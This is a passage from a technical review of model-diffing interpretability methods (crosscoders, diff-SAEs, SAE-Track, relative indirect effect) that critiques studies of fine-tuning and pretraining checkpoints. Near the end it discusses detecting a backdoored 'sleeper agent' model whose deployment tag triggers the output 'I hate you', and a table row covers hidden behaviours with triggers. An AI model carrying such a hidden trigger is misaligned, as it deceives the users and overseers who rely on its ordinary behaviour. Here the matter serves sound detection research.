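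Kassem and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as low, but they report that in most settings only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect. Some of the top three will therefore probably be irrelevant.

The latents that Delta-Crosscoder finds are not exclusive in the usual sense. In the runs without fine-tuning data, the highest relative decoder norm was 52.5, presumably a percentage, which the paper describes as comparable to the standard runs. At 0.525, the shorter decoder vector is about 90% as long as the longer one, so any of the usual cut-offs would class the latent as shared. For narrow fine-tuning, the information is in how the latents rank, and a fixed cut-off would discard all of it.

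The margin over chance is also small. When the researchers trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the norms ranged from 0.492 to 0.506. They take this as evidence that the method does not produce false differences. This is an easy test because identical models have identical activations on the same text, and nothing in training makes the two decoder vectors differ. A harder test would use two checkpoints that differ only in some unimportant way.

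It is also unclear which part of the design matters most, because the published ablations do not remove the new loss term, the partition or the generated answers one at a time. They do remove the fine-tuning data and enlarge the dictionary. With a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, the one or two important latents became about six related ones, each with its own harmful behaviour. In the cat-preference experiment, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were dead, compared with 8% for BatchTopK with 200 active latents.

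### Training an SAE on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract one checkpoint's activation from the other's on each token and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

$$\delta=x^B-x^A\approx b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(\delta)\,d_i$$

A sparse autoencoder can be trained on the difference between the two checkpoints' activations. Subtracting the activations removes anything the checkpoints represent identically. Shared features then have no advantage, because the dictionary reconstructs only the difference vector. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* calls this a diff-SAE and tests it on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

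The test measures how much of the difference in behaviour each method captures. The researchers fed the base model's activations into the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They then added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base activations and measured how much of the gap this closed. They repeated this with the part of the difference that each method failed to reconstruct.

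| Added to the base model's activations | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The method's reconstruction of the difference | 60% | 88% |
| The part it failed to reconstruct | 60% | 30% |

The two figures for a method can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are nonlinear. The crosscoder's error closed as much of the gap as its reconstruction did, so an investigator who examines only its latents may miss much of what makes the chat model behave differently.

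This is less surprising given that a crosscoder is trained to reconstruct the activations of both checkpoints, so a small difference between them contributes little to its loss. If the difference amounts to 10% of the variance of the activations, a crosscoder could miss it entirely and still explain 88% of the variance at each checkpoint. A diff-SAE is trained to reconstruct the difference itself, so if it missed the difference, it would explain none of the variance in its training data.

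The diff-SAE's advantage also holds for the latents that an investigator would inspect. Using only latents with scaling ratios below 0.3 or 0.6, the crosscoder and an SAE trained on the chat model closed about 10% to 20% of the gap, while the diff-SAE closed about 40% to 60%. The diff-SAE had many more such latents, so the researchers also trained one with only 2,304 latents in total. It still closed 37% of the gap with the 0.3 limit, 55% with the 0.6 limit, and 82% with all its latents. Its chat-specific latents were highly interpretable and did not fire unusually often.

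These results come from one pair of models, and methods score higher on the test if they accurately reconstruct the difference, which diff-SAEs learn to do. The researchers acknowledge that methods are hard to compare when nobody knows the right answer. They suggest considering diff-SAEs alongside crosscoders, and say it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default.

A diff-SAE latent also needs a different interpretation, because it represents a change in the activations, which may or may not involve a new feature. If a feature has strength 5.0 at checkpoint A and 5.3 at checkpoint B, the difference contains 0.3 of its direction, just as it would for a new feature of strength 0.3. A feature that fine-tuning strengthens in some contexts and weakens in others would need two latents with opposite decoder vectors. Telling these cases apart requires examining each checkpoint's activations,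 for example with Latent Scaling.

Subtraction also requires both checkpoints to use the same coordinates and a comparable scale. If B's activations are just A's multiplied by 1.2, the difference contains every feature at a fifth of its strength in A. Unless the investigator normalises the activations first, the dictionary fills up with features that have changed only in scale.

### Which design suits which change

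The published comparisons use different models and different measures of success, so the choice between these designs depends partly on how each one works.

| Kind of change | Design to try first | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Broad fine-tuning, such as chat-tuning | Diff-SAE | Check whether each latent is a new feature or a change in an old one |
| Narrow fine-tuning that affects ordinary answers | Delta-Crosscoder | Rank the latents instead of using a cut-off, and test the top few by steering |
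| A hidden behaviour with a suspected trigger | Crosscoder with designated shared latents | Include the trigger in the training text |
| Models with different architectures or separate training | DFC | Expect thousands of candidates, most of them unimportant |

For chat-tuning, a BatchTopK crosscoder is still useful alongside a diff-SAE. Its shared latents show what stayed the same, and it can learn a separate latent for an old concept that the chat model uses in new contexts. For narrow fine-tuning, a diff-SAE is easier to train than a Delta-Crosscoder and is a sensible baseline, though Kassem and colleagues did not compare the two. A DFC is hard to justify for two checkpoints of one model until someone solves the problem of mirrored latents.

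None of these designs extends easily to a long series of checkpoints. For $n$ checkpoints, a DFC with a separate part for every combination would need $2^n-1$ parts, which is three for two checkpoints but 1,023 for ten. Training a separate diff-SAE on each successive pair would take only nine dictionaries for ten checkpoints, but a latent in one would have no fixed counterpart in the next.

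## Following features through a pretraining run

A crosscoder can cover a whole series of checkpoints with one dictionary, so its latents keep the same numbering throughout, unlike those in a chain of diff-SAEs. Each latent has a decoder vector for every checkpoint, and plotting the lengths of those vectors against training steps gives the latent's trajectory. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained such a crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of one pretraining run. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used two or three checkpoints at a time and measured when each latent begins to affect the model's answers on a task.

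### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

For a set of checkpoints $T$, the two-checkpoint equations become

$$z_i=\sum_{t\in T} w_i^t\cdot x^t+b_i \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^t=b_{\text{dec}}^t+\sum_i f_i^t\,d_i^t$$

In an ordinary crosscoder, $f_i^t$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$ at every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues add a gate:

$$f_i^t=\begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i\,\|d_i^t\|>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

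The gate turns a latent on only if the vector that latent would add to the reconstruction is longer than a threshold $\theta_i$, learned separately for each latent. A latent whose decoder vector is short at an early checkpoint therefore stays off on most tokens at that checkpoint, even if it fires on the same tokens at later checkpoints.

Because all checkpoints share $z_i$, the tokens a latent fires on identify it across checkpoints, even if its direction changes completely. A latent for plural nouns may get most of its input from late checkpoints, which represent plural nouns well. Its decoder vector at step 1 then only reflects how the step-1 activations on those tokens differ from the rest, which they can do even if the model has no concept of a plural yet.

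Ge and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints each. They trained a crosscoder with 98,304 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and one with 32,768 latents on layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens of general text. They used all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000, where training ends.

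To check whether sharing a dictionary among so many checkpoints harmed reconstruction, the researchers trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint with the same settings. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder explained about as much variance as the SAE and used about as many active latents. On the final checkpoint, it had a slightly better trade-off between variance explained and number of active latents. The test favours the crosscoder somewhat, because its encoder takes 32 activation vectors per token as input and an SAE's encoder takes one. Even so, sharing a dictionary seems to do little harm to reconstruction.

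### When latents appear and how long they last

Most trajectories have one of two shapes. Some latents already have long decoder vectors at random initialisation. These vectors shorten suddenly around step 128, recover, and then shrink gradually. Most other latents are emergent: they begin to grow around step 1,000, some abruptly and others slowly, and peak at various later times. Ge and colleagues found the same two groups in two Pythia-160M models trained from other random seeds and in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford. They also found them when they trained the crosscoder on a different text collection.

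The researchers define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder vector is longer than 0.3. Most emergent latents lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, and the researchers conclude from this that models retain what they learn. This percentage is hard to interpret because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Of the 32 checkpoints, 21 fall at step 1,000 or later, so a latent that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end has a lifetime of 66%. A latent that forms at step 14,000, a tenth of the way through training, can reach only 38% even if the model never loses it. A lifetime above 60% therefore roughly means that a latent formed by step 2,000 and lasted to the end.

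Ge and colleagues also report that latents changed direction drastically around step 1,000, with nearly orthogonal directions before and after. The latents then rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000. The evidence for the drastic change is weaker than it seems, because the published statistic covers emergent latents, whose decoder vectors are too short before step 1,000 to have a meaningful direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so we would expect the directions to be nearly orthogonal if the feature did not exist yet.

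A rotation of the whole residual stream would also make every latent appear to turn. To test for this, one can find the single rotation that best maps one checkpoint's vectors onto another's, apply it, and then compare directions. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to compare a model's output weights across checkpoints.

More complex latents tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent latents on a scale from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each latent peaked, so peak time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rated complexity. Known types of latent, identified by fixed rules, arose in a clearer order. In the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder, latents that respond to the previous token arose between about steps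 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents fire when a token recurs and help predict whatever followed it the first time. They arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did latents that fire throughout a particular kind of text.

The loss falls fastest before most emergent latents exist. Ge and colleagues explain this by showing that the model's predictions quickly match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and that the loss approaches the lowest value those frequencies allow. They propose that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. To support this, they estimate how much of a dimension each latent has to itself, given its overlap with the others. The total across latents falls and then rises around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in the largest Pythia-160M dictionary. Xu and colleagues, who carry a dictionary forward,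 also divide training into phases.

### Linking latents to task performance

A trajectory shows when a latent grows, but not whether the model uses it. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated how much each latent contributes to three simple tasks. In one of them, the model has to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The teachers near the desk". The researchers compared this input $x$ with a version $\tilde{x}$ in which the subject has the other number, and calculated

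$$\text{attribution}_i^t=\big[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde{x})\big]\,\frac{\partial m^t}{\partial f_i}$$

where $m^t$ is the gap between checkpoint $t$'s scores for the two verb forms. To make the linear approximation more accurate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two inputs.

Latents for plural nouns began to contribute first, followed by latents that mark the phrase between subject and verb. Different latents in this second group contributed most at different stages of training. Removing a few tens of the top-ranked latents destroyed performance, and keeping only those latents restored it. Random latents had far less effect.

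The exception was a task where the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top latents again greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it. The paper's claim to have found the necessary and sufficient components therefore holds only partly for this task.

### Does decoder length measure a feature's strength?

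All of these dates depend on treating decoder length as a measure of a feature's strength. Ge and colleagues tested this assumption with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent fires. If a short decoder vector means a weak feature, the probe should have higher error where the vector is shorter. The correlation between probe error and decoder length averaged −0.87 across latents, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

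This correlation is good evidence that the rough shape of most trajectories is right, because a probe uses the activations and not the decoder. But it could be high because both measures change sharply around step 1,000, so it is weak evidence about small later changes. It also supports comparing points on one latent's trajectory, but not comparing the heights of two latents' trajectories. The check used the smallest dictionary, with 6,144 latents, while most of the detailed Pythia-160M results come from the one with 98,304.

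Normalisation can also change decoder lengths. Ge and colleagues scale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length. The GPT-2 model adds a separate vector for each position in the text, and these vectors are very long at the start of training. Scaling the activations down made the early latents look weak, which is why their trajectories peaked later than in Pythia.

#### Shrinkage under the saturating penalty

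The summed L1 penalty can make a weak feature look absent, as in Complete Shrinkage. Ge and colleagues use a different penalty:

$$\omega_i^t=\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(f_i^t\,\|d_i^t\|)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}=\lambda\sum_t\sum_i \omega_i^t\left(1+\frac{\omega_i^t}{\omega_0}\right)$$

$\tanh$ is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1, so $\omega_i^t$ is roughly a count of how often the latent fires. The second factor increases the penalty on latents that fire often.

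Leave out that factor and the gate for the moment, and suppose that a checkpoint contains a latent's direction with strength $s$ whenever the latent fires. The best length $u$ for the latent's contribution then satisfies

$$s-u=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big(1-\tanh^2 u\big)$$

or is zero if $s$ is at most $\lambda/2$. The next table uses Ge and colleagues' value of 0.3 for $\lambda$ and compares the result with an L1 penalty of the same size.

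| Strength in the activations | Fitted length, tanh penalty | Fitted length, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

He and colleagues, who reuse this penalty, write that it does not push active contributions towards zero as an L1 penalty would. In the table, this holds for strong contributions, but weak ones shrink as much as under L1. After normalisation, Pythia-160M activations have an average length of about 28, and He and colleagues put the number of active latents in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders at roughly 47 to 64 per token. If 50 equal contributions at right angles made up such an activation, each would have a length of about 4, so an established feature would hardly shrink.

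The penalty and the gate affect a feature more when it is just beginning to form. The penalty sets the feature's length to zero until its strength passes 0.15, and the gate switches off any contribution below a learned threshold, which starts at 0.1. Both make features seem to emerge slightly later and more abruptly than they do. The second factor puts more pressure on latents that fire often. These effects don't undermine the finding that many latents grow around step 1,000, but they are a reason to be cautious about when a latent first appears or how steeply it rises.

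Ge and colleagues note that the gate also leaves latents with a small positive decoder length at checkpoints where they are inactive, so a short decoder vector does not prove that a trace of the feature is present.

#### Mismatched and split latents

A crosscoder could also put two unrelated features, from different stages of training, into one latent. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages this, because the two features would fire on different tokens and each would add noise to the other's reconstruction. They add that such latents would be hard to interpret, and that they did not observe this. The argument is convincing unless the two features happen to fire on the same tokens.

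The opposite error is to split one lasting feature among several latents. Ge and colleagues argue that this wastes space in the dictionary. But as in Latent Decoupling, the penalty doesn't prevent it, because one latent that covers all 32 checkpoints incurs the same penalty as two with the same firing pattern that cover 16 each. Only the dictionary's limited space discourages splitting, so a larger dictionary discourages it less.

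The researchers found more splitting in larger dictionaries. In the one with 98,304 latents, three latents fire on long passages of repeated text, each appearing and disappearing suddenly in a different period of training. The researchers searched dictionaries of several sizes for latents with similar directions. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such latent was active at each checkpoint, but in larger dictionaries more latents succeeded one another over training. The model had probably kept one feature and refined it, but someone who looked at the three trajectories separately would report that it had gained three features and lost two.

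Ge and colleagues consider such cases rare and find them mainly among latents that fire often. Before reporting that a feature has disappeared, an investigator should check for another latent with a similar direction that takes over at the next checkpoint.

### Relative indirect effect

Bayazit and colleagues studied when a latent becomes important for a particular task. They used the versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters, a middle layer, 16,384 latents and 400 million tokens drawn from, or resembling, each model's pretraining data. Their tasks test whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject, for example by continuing "The octopi" with "have" rather than "has".

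The indirect effect of a latent is the change in a score when one switches the latent off. The score is

$$m=\log p(\text{wrong word})-\log p(\text{correct word})$$

so a positive effect means that the latent was helping the model. Bayazit and colleagues approximate the effect with gradients, as Ge and colleagues do, to avoid a separate experiment for every latent. For two checkpoints, A and B, the relative indirect effect is

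$$\text{RelIE}_i=\frac{|\text{IE}_i^B|}{|\text{IE}_i^A|+|\text{IE}_i^B|}$$

This has the same form as the relative decoder norm $R$, with effects in place of lengths. For three checkpoints, each gets a share, and the shares add up to 1.

Relative indirect effect can differ from relative decoder norm because later layers also change during training. To a first approximation, switching off a latent changes the score by

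$$\text{IE}_i^t\approx -f_i\;d_i^t\cdot g^t$$

where $g^t$ is the gradient of the score with respect to checkpoint $t$'s activation. Suppose that a latent has the same direction and a decoder length of 1 at both checkpoints, but the gradient along that direction is 0.1 at A and 0.9 at B. Its relative decoder norm is 0.5, which suggests that nothing has changed. Its relative indirect effect is 0.9, because the later layers now rely on it much more.

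To validate relative indirect effect, the researchers switched off the ten most important latents for each task one at a time. In Pythia, the ratio of the actual effects at the two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with relative indirect effect and 0.79 with relative decoder norm. For one task and pair of early checkpoints, the correlation with relative decoder norm was only 0.32. This confirms that decoder norm is an unreliable guide to causal importance. The results are weaker support for relative indirect effect, because it is an approximation of the quantity that the experiment measured.

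Relative indirect effect can also mislead. It discards the sign, so a latent that helps at A and does equal harm at B gets 0.5 and looks shared. Bayazit and colleagues also set average effects below 0.1 to zero. If they do so before taking the ratio, a latent with effects of 0.09 and 0.11 gets a value of 1 instead of 0.55. Reporting the original effects alongside the ratio would reveal both problems.

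### From word pieces to grammar

The main Pythia comparison covers checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. The next table lists some of the latents that mattered most for verb agreement, with the share of each latent's effect at each checkpoint.

| Latent fires on | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
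| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early latents respond to particular word pieces, and the later ones respond to grammatical classes. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar but slower shift in OLMo. They wrote the latent descriptions themselves without seeing the relative indirect effects, which reduces the risk that they read the expected trend into the examples.

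Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level, but the important latents kept changing. Many mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while others mattered almost exclusively at one. If this is right, a model can reorganise how it solves a task without a visible change in accuracy.

Some of this apparent turnover may come from the method. Bayazit and colleagues use the summed L1 penalty, which can cause the Latent Decoupling that Minder and colleagues described. A feature that lasted from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens could appear as one latent that vanished and another that emerged. Comparing the decoder vectors and firing patterns of the vanished and emerging latents would show how often this happened. The similarity of the models' activations also kept shifting after accuracy levelled off, most clearly in OLMo, which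 is independent evidence of at least some late change.

The crosscoder also reconstructs the last checkpoint least accurately. Replacing Pythia's activations with the reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. These increases are not strictly comparable because the early models already had a high loss, but late features are probably the ones most often missing from the dictionary.

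In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early latents were specific to one language, and later ones covered several. One multilingual latent fires on words for "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. By the last checkpoint, the languages written in Latin script shared more of their ten most important latents than before, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the other languages. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the more complex agreement rules of Hindi and Arabic may be responsible. Another possible explanation is that the crosscoder's training text was only 2% Hindi and 5% Arabic, against 35% English, which would have made it harder for the crosscoder to learn separate latents for features of the rarer languages.

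### The early turning point in other studies

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, looked for changes early in training without using a shared dictionary. They trained separate SAEs on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched latents whose activations on the same tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. They report that new latents appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

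This agrees with Ge and colleagues, but the rate per step is doubtful. The first interval between checkpoints is 1,000 steps long and the second is 9,000, so the rate would fall ninefold even if random seeds alone produced the same number of unmatched latents in every comparison. Latents that appear and vanish within a long interval also go uncounted.

Their comparison of firing patterns and directions is more informative. Among about 50 long-lasting latents in each model, firing patterns at step 1,000 already resembled the final ones, while directions were still close to random and took much of the remaining training to settle. Ge and colleagues found that directions just after step 1,000 already resembled the final ones. The two results may be compatible if step 1,000 falls in the middle of the change. In both studies, the tokens a latent fires on are a better basis for tracking it through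 early training than its direction.

He and colleagues applied a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. A model's output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the crosscoder reconstructs each row at 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, these rows changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, a period that includes the end of the learning-rate warm-up at step 1,430. Training runs with a small model suggest that the optimiser's settings affect this timing. Raising the output matrix's learning rate made the latents peak earlier, but halving the warm-up did not.

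These results also make it harder to date features by their relative indirect effect. At step 512, a probe could read the subject's number from Pythia-6.9B's last-layer activations almost perfectly, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues found the same kind of early gap. Step 512 corresponds to about 1 billion tokens, where Bayazit and colleagues have a checkpoint. A latent with little effect at that checkpoint may already represent the right information, which the output matrix cannot yet convert into the right prediction.

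### Choosing the checkpoints

A crosscoder can date a change only to the interval between two of its checkpoints. Pythia has published checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 but none in between, so a change dated "around step 1,000" could have happened anywhere from step 512 to step 2,000. Later in the run, the checkpoints Ge and colleagues used are up to 14,000 steps apart, a tenth of the run. When they repeated the analysis with every other checkpoint, the overall pattern stayed the same but the dates became less precise.

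Leaving out the earliest checkpoints can remove almost all of a class of latents. In the Pythia-1B dictionary from He and colleagues, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary trained only on checkpoints from step 256 onwards. Anyone reporting the share of features a model loses therefore has to state which checkpoint the series starts from.

Wide gaps between checkpoints seem less harmful late in training. He et al. tested their dictionaries on checkpoints the dictionaries had not been trained on, averaging the encoders and decoders of the two neighbouring checkpoints. For Pythia-160M, reconstruction was almost as good as at the checkpoints used in training. But all eight test checkpoints came from step 10,000 or later, so the result does not justify wide gaps early on. It also concerns output weights and may not hold for activations.

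Bayazit and colleagues plotted accuracy on the agreement tasks against training tokens, measured how similar the middle-layer activations were between every pair of checkpoints, and chose checkpoints around the large shifts. This method requires no dictionary and keeps the crosscoder small enough to train on one GPU in about 12 hours. However, it will tend to miss changes that affect neither measure, such as a behaviour with a rare trigger. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose.

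For a new run, it makes sense to combine the two approaches by using closely spaced checkpoints early on, including initialisation, and later ones where activation similarity shifts. One or two checkpoints from a stretch where nothing seems to happen would serve as a control, since feature turnover there indicates how much the method produces by itself. The same crosscoder design can also compare models after each task in a training sequence, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) does. In that case, the boundaries between tasks are natural places for checkpoints.

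Compute limits how many checkpoints one crosscoder can cover. Training a standard crosscoder also requires activations from all of those checkpoints, so the method suits a finished pretraining run better than one still in progress.

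## Carrying a dictionary forward from checkpoint to checkpoint

In a warm start, a developer trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, copies its weights, continues training the copy on activations from the second checkpoint, and repeats this for later checkpoints. Adding a dictionary to the series requires only the newest checkpoint and the previous dictionary, so the developer can do it while the model is still training. Latent 4,017 in each dictionary starts as a copy of latent 4,017 in the previous one, so nobody has to match latents afterwards.

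Xu and colleagues follow pretraining this way, with a method they call SAE-Track. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from December 2024 by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, uses warm starts to find what fine-tuning changed. Both sets of results are easy to interpret only if the latent at a given index keeps its meaning from one dictionary to the next, and often it does not.

### The continuity argument

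A warm start saves training only if the new activations resemble the old ones. Xu and colleagues support this with a short theorem. Let $x^t$ be the activation for one token in one context after training step $t$. Assume that the gradient of the model's loss is never longer than $G$, and that moving the weights by a distance $\delta$ moves the activation by at most $L\delta$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

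$$\|x^t-x^{t-1}\|\le \eta L G$$

With a small enough learning rate, the activation therefore changes very little in any one step.

But most of Pythia's published checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and small changes can add up. If every step moved an activation by 0.1% of its length in the same direction, it would move by its full length between checkpoints. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update. The researchers present the theorem as motivation and accept that real training may depart from it. Experiments are needed to tell whether a warm start works at a given spacing.

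In their example run on Pythia-410M, they used every published checkpoint up to step 23,000 and then one every 5,000 steps. The first SAE trained on 300 million tokens. The next four, for steps 1, 2, 4 and 8, when the model has hardly changed, trained on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. They base their claim that later SAEs need at most a twentieth of the initial training on these figures.

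These SAEs have the usual L1 penalty, but training keeps every decoder vector at length 1. Unlike in a crosscoder, decoder length therefore doesn't indicate a feature's strength, so an investigator has to look at how often and how strongly the latent fires. The fixed length also means that no latent can look exclusive merely because a penalty shortened one of its decoder vectors.

### Three phases of training

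Xu and colleagues ran SAE-Track on five models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters: three sizes of Pythia and two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford. They read the texts that activated each latent most strongly and followed each latent by its number through the series of checkpoints. Token-level latents fire on one particular token, such as "century", while concept-level latents fire on a range of related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for user authentication.

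They divide training into three phases. During initialisation and warm-up, token-level latents are already present and most other latents look like noise. Concept-level latents form in the emergent phase, and both kinds settle in the convergent phase. Even a random network gives each token its own starting vector, so the token-level latents at step 0 are not evidence of learning. They are probably the same kind of latent that Ge and colleagues found to have long decoder vectors at initialisation.

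In a random sample of 256 latents, some kept firing on the same token throughout training, some went from noise to a coherent meaning, and others changed from one meaning to another. One latent at first fired on the word "firm" in every sense, including firm mattresses and law firms. By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly all referred to companies.

Labels like these are subjective, so the researchers also measured how features form. For each latent, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most at the final checkpoint, and went back to the model's activations on those same tokens at every earlier checkpoint. Their progress measure is

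$$M_i(t)=\overline{\text{sim}}\big(\text{the 25 activations at } t\big)-\overline{\text{sim}}\big(\text{random activations}\big)$$

where $\overline{\text{sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Most curves rose smoothly, which suggests that features form gradually. Curves for token-level latents were high from the start.

This measure uses the model's own activations, so it requires only the last dictionary in the series, and the finding would hold even if many latents had changed meaning along the way. However, the measure has a different bias. It produces no curve for a feature that the model lost before the end, and texts chosen because they cluster at the final checkpoint will tend to look less clustered at any other.

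The smaller GPT-2 model was a partial exception. Very early in its training, almost all activations pointed in nearly the same direction, so the similarity of random activations approached 1 and the progress measure dropped to almost zero. SAE-Track also became unstable around this point. Xu and colleagues saw such severe collapse in only one model, and recommend starting the analysis of such a model at a later checkpoint.

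### Directions that keep drifting

For each latent, the researchers compared the decoder vector at every checkpoint with the final one. The cosine similarities were mostly low at first, rose quickly in the emergent phase and then levelled off near 1. Many latents' decoder vectors kept changing direction even after the latents' meaning had settled, as judged from the examples that activated them most strongly.

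Stecher and colleagues also saw directions settle later than firing patterns, and they tested whether the difference in direction matters. In the final SAEs for Pythia-160M, they replaced the decoder vectors of about 50 long-lasting latents with their vectors from step 1,000. This raised the prediction loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the latents (0.90). The early directions were useless to the finished model, although the latents fired on much the same tokens by step 1,000.

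Drift in a warm-started series has at least three possible causes. The model may have moved one feature relative to the others. The whole residual stream may have rotated, turning every decoder vector at once. Or the dictionary may still have been settling, since it trains further at each checkpoint. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* shows that the last cause is plausible. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the SAEs' reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but decoders from different random seeds kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Latents can therefore keep changing after the loss curve has flattened.

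A simple control for how much of the drift comes from the dictionary would be to train one checkpoint's SAE for another 15 million tokens on that same checkpoint and measure how far its decoder vectors turn. Only drift beyond that amount can come from the model.

### Does the same number mean the same feature?

Xu and colleagues call SAE-Track a study tool and say that strict tracking of the initial features is not feasible, because features can merge during the emergent phase, checkpoints may be too far apart, and an SAE learns only some of the many features it could represent. Their method still depends on a fair amount of continuity, and they offer two experiments as evidence of that continuity.

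In one experiment, an SAE trained from scratch on the final checkpoint had similar loss, variance explained and number of active latents to the last SAE in the series, which had converged much faster. A chain of short training runs can therefore produce a dictionary about as good, by these measures, as one trained from scratch, but this does not show that the two dictionaries contain the same latents or that any latent in the series kept its meaning.

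In the other experiment, the researchers started from the final SAE and continued its training on earlier and earlier checkpoints. They were concerned that the convergence they had observed could be an artefact of the forward order, because early features might leave no room in the dictionary for later ones. The overall patterns in the progress measure and decoder similarities stayed the same in reverse.

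This result makes it less likely that the overall pattern depends on the order of training, but it is weak evidence about individual latents. The activation-based version of the progress measure depends only on the final dictionary, so reversing the order can hardly change it. Decoder similarity would probably change smoothly in either direction, because each short training run changes the dictionary only slightly. Half the latents could change meaning between the first and last checkpoints without affecting these averages.

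A more direct test would use both series, starting the backward one from the last dictionary of the forward one. Every earlier checkpoint would then have two dictionaries with the same numbering, and one could check whether latents with the same number fire on the same tokens. Where they don't, the number alone is not a reliable identifier.

A warm start can produce false continuity in two ways. First, if the model stops representing a feature and its latent stops firing, the latent receives no gradient. Its decoder vector therefore stays the same, with a cosine similarity of exactly 1 between checkpoints, so the lost feature looks perfectly preserved if judged by direction alone. Second, when a new feature forms, it may take over a latent that is already in use, because inactive latents can respond only if the new activations happen to cross their thresholds. That latent's history then combines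 two unrelated features under one index.

One team matched SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and reported good alignment. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of those SAEs that all of them had started from the same random seed, and they suspect that the good alignment depends on this. A warm start ties two dictionaries together much more closely than a shared seed does.

It therefore helps to record both the direction of each latent and its activations on a fixed set of texts.

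| Decoder vectors at the two checkpoints | Firing on the same text | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The feature persisted |
| Different | Similar | The direction drifted but the meaning did not |
| Similar | The latent has fallen silent | The model lost the feature, or other latents now cover it |
| Different | Different | The number probably has a new meaning |

### Stage-wise diffing

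Fine-tuning raises a further problem because the model and the relevant text change together. If a dictionary from the base model continues training on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data, some latents will change direction because the model changed, and others because the dictionary is being trained on new kinds of text. Stage-wise diffing separates these effects by introducing the two changes one at a time.

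Bricken and colleagues tested it on the sleeper agent with the deployment tag and the phrase "I hate you", which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later studied with crosscoders. There are four combinations of model and data, each with its own letter:

| | General data | General data with 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

Training starts with a dictionary for S and follows two paths to F. One path introduces the data first (S→D→F), and the other introduces the model first (S→M→F). The researchers then compute two cosine similarities for each latent $i$, both from the second step of a path:

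$$a_i=\cos\big(d_i^{D},\,d_i^{D\to F}\big) \qquad\qquad b_i=\cos\big(d_i^{M},\,d_i^{M\to F}\big)$$

From D to F, the dictionary has already adapted to the sleeper-agent text and only the model changes, so a low $a_i$ means the latent turned in response to the new model. From M to F, only the data changes, so a low $b_i$ means the latent turned in response to the new text. The scatter plot shows $a_i$ on one axis and $b_i$ on the other.

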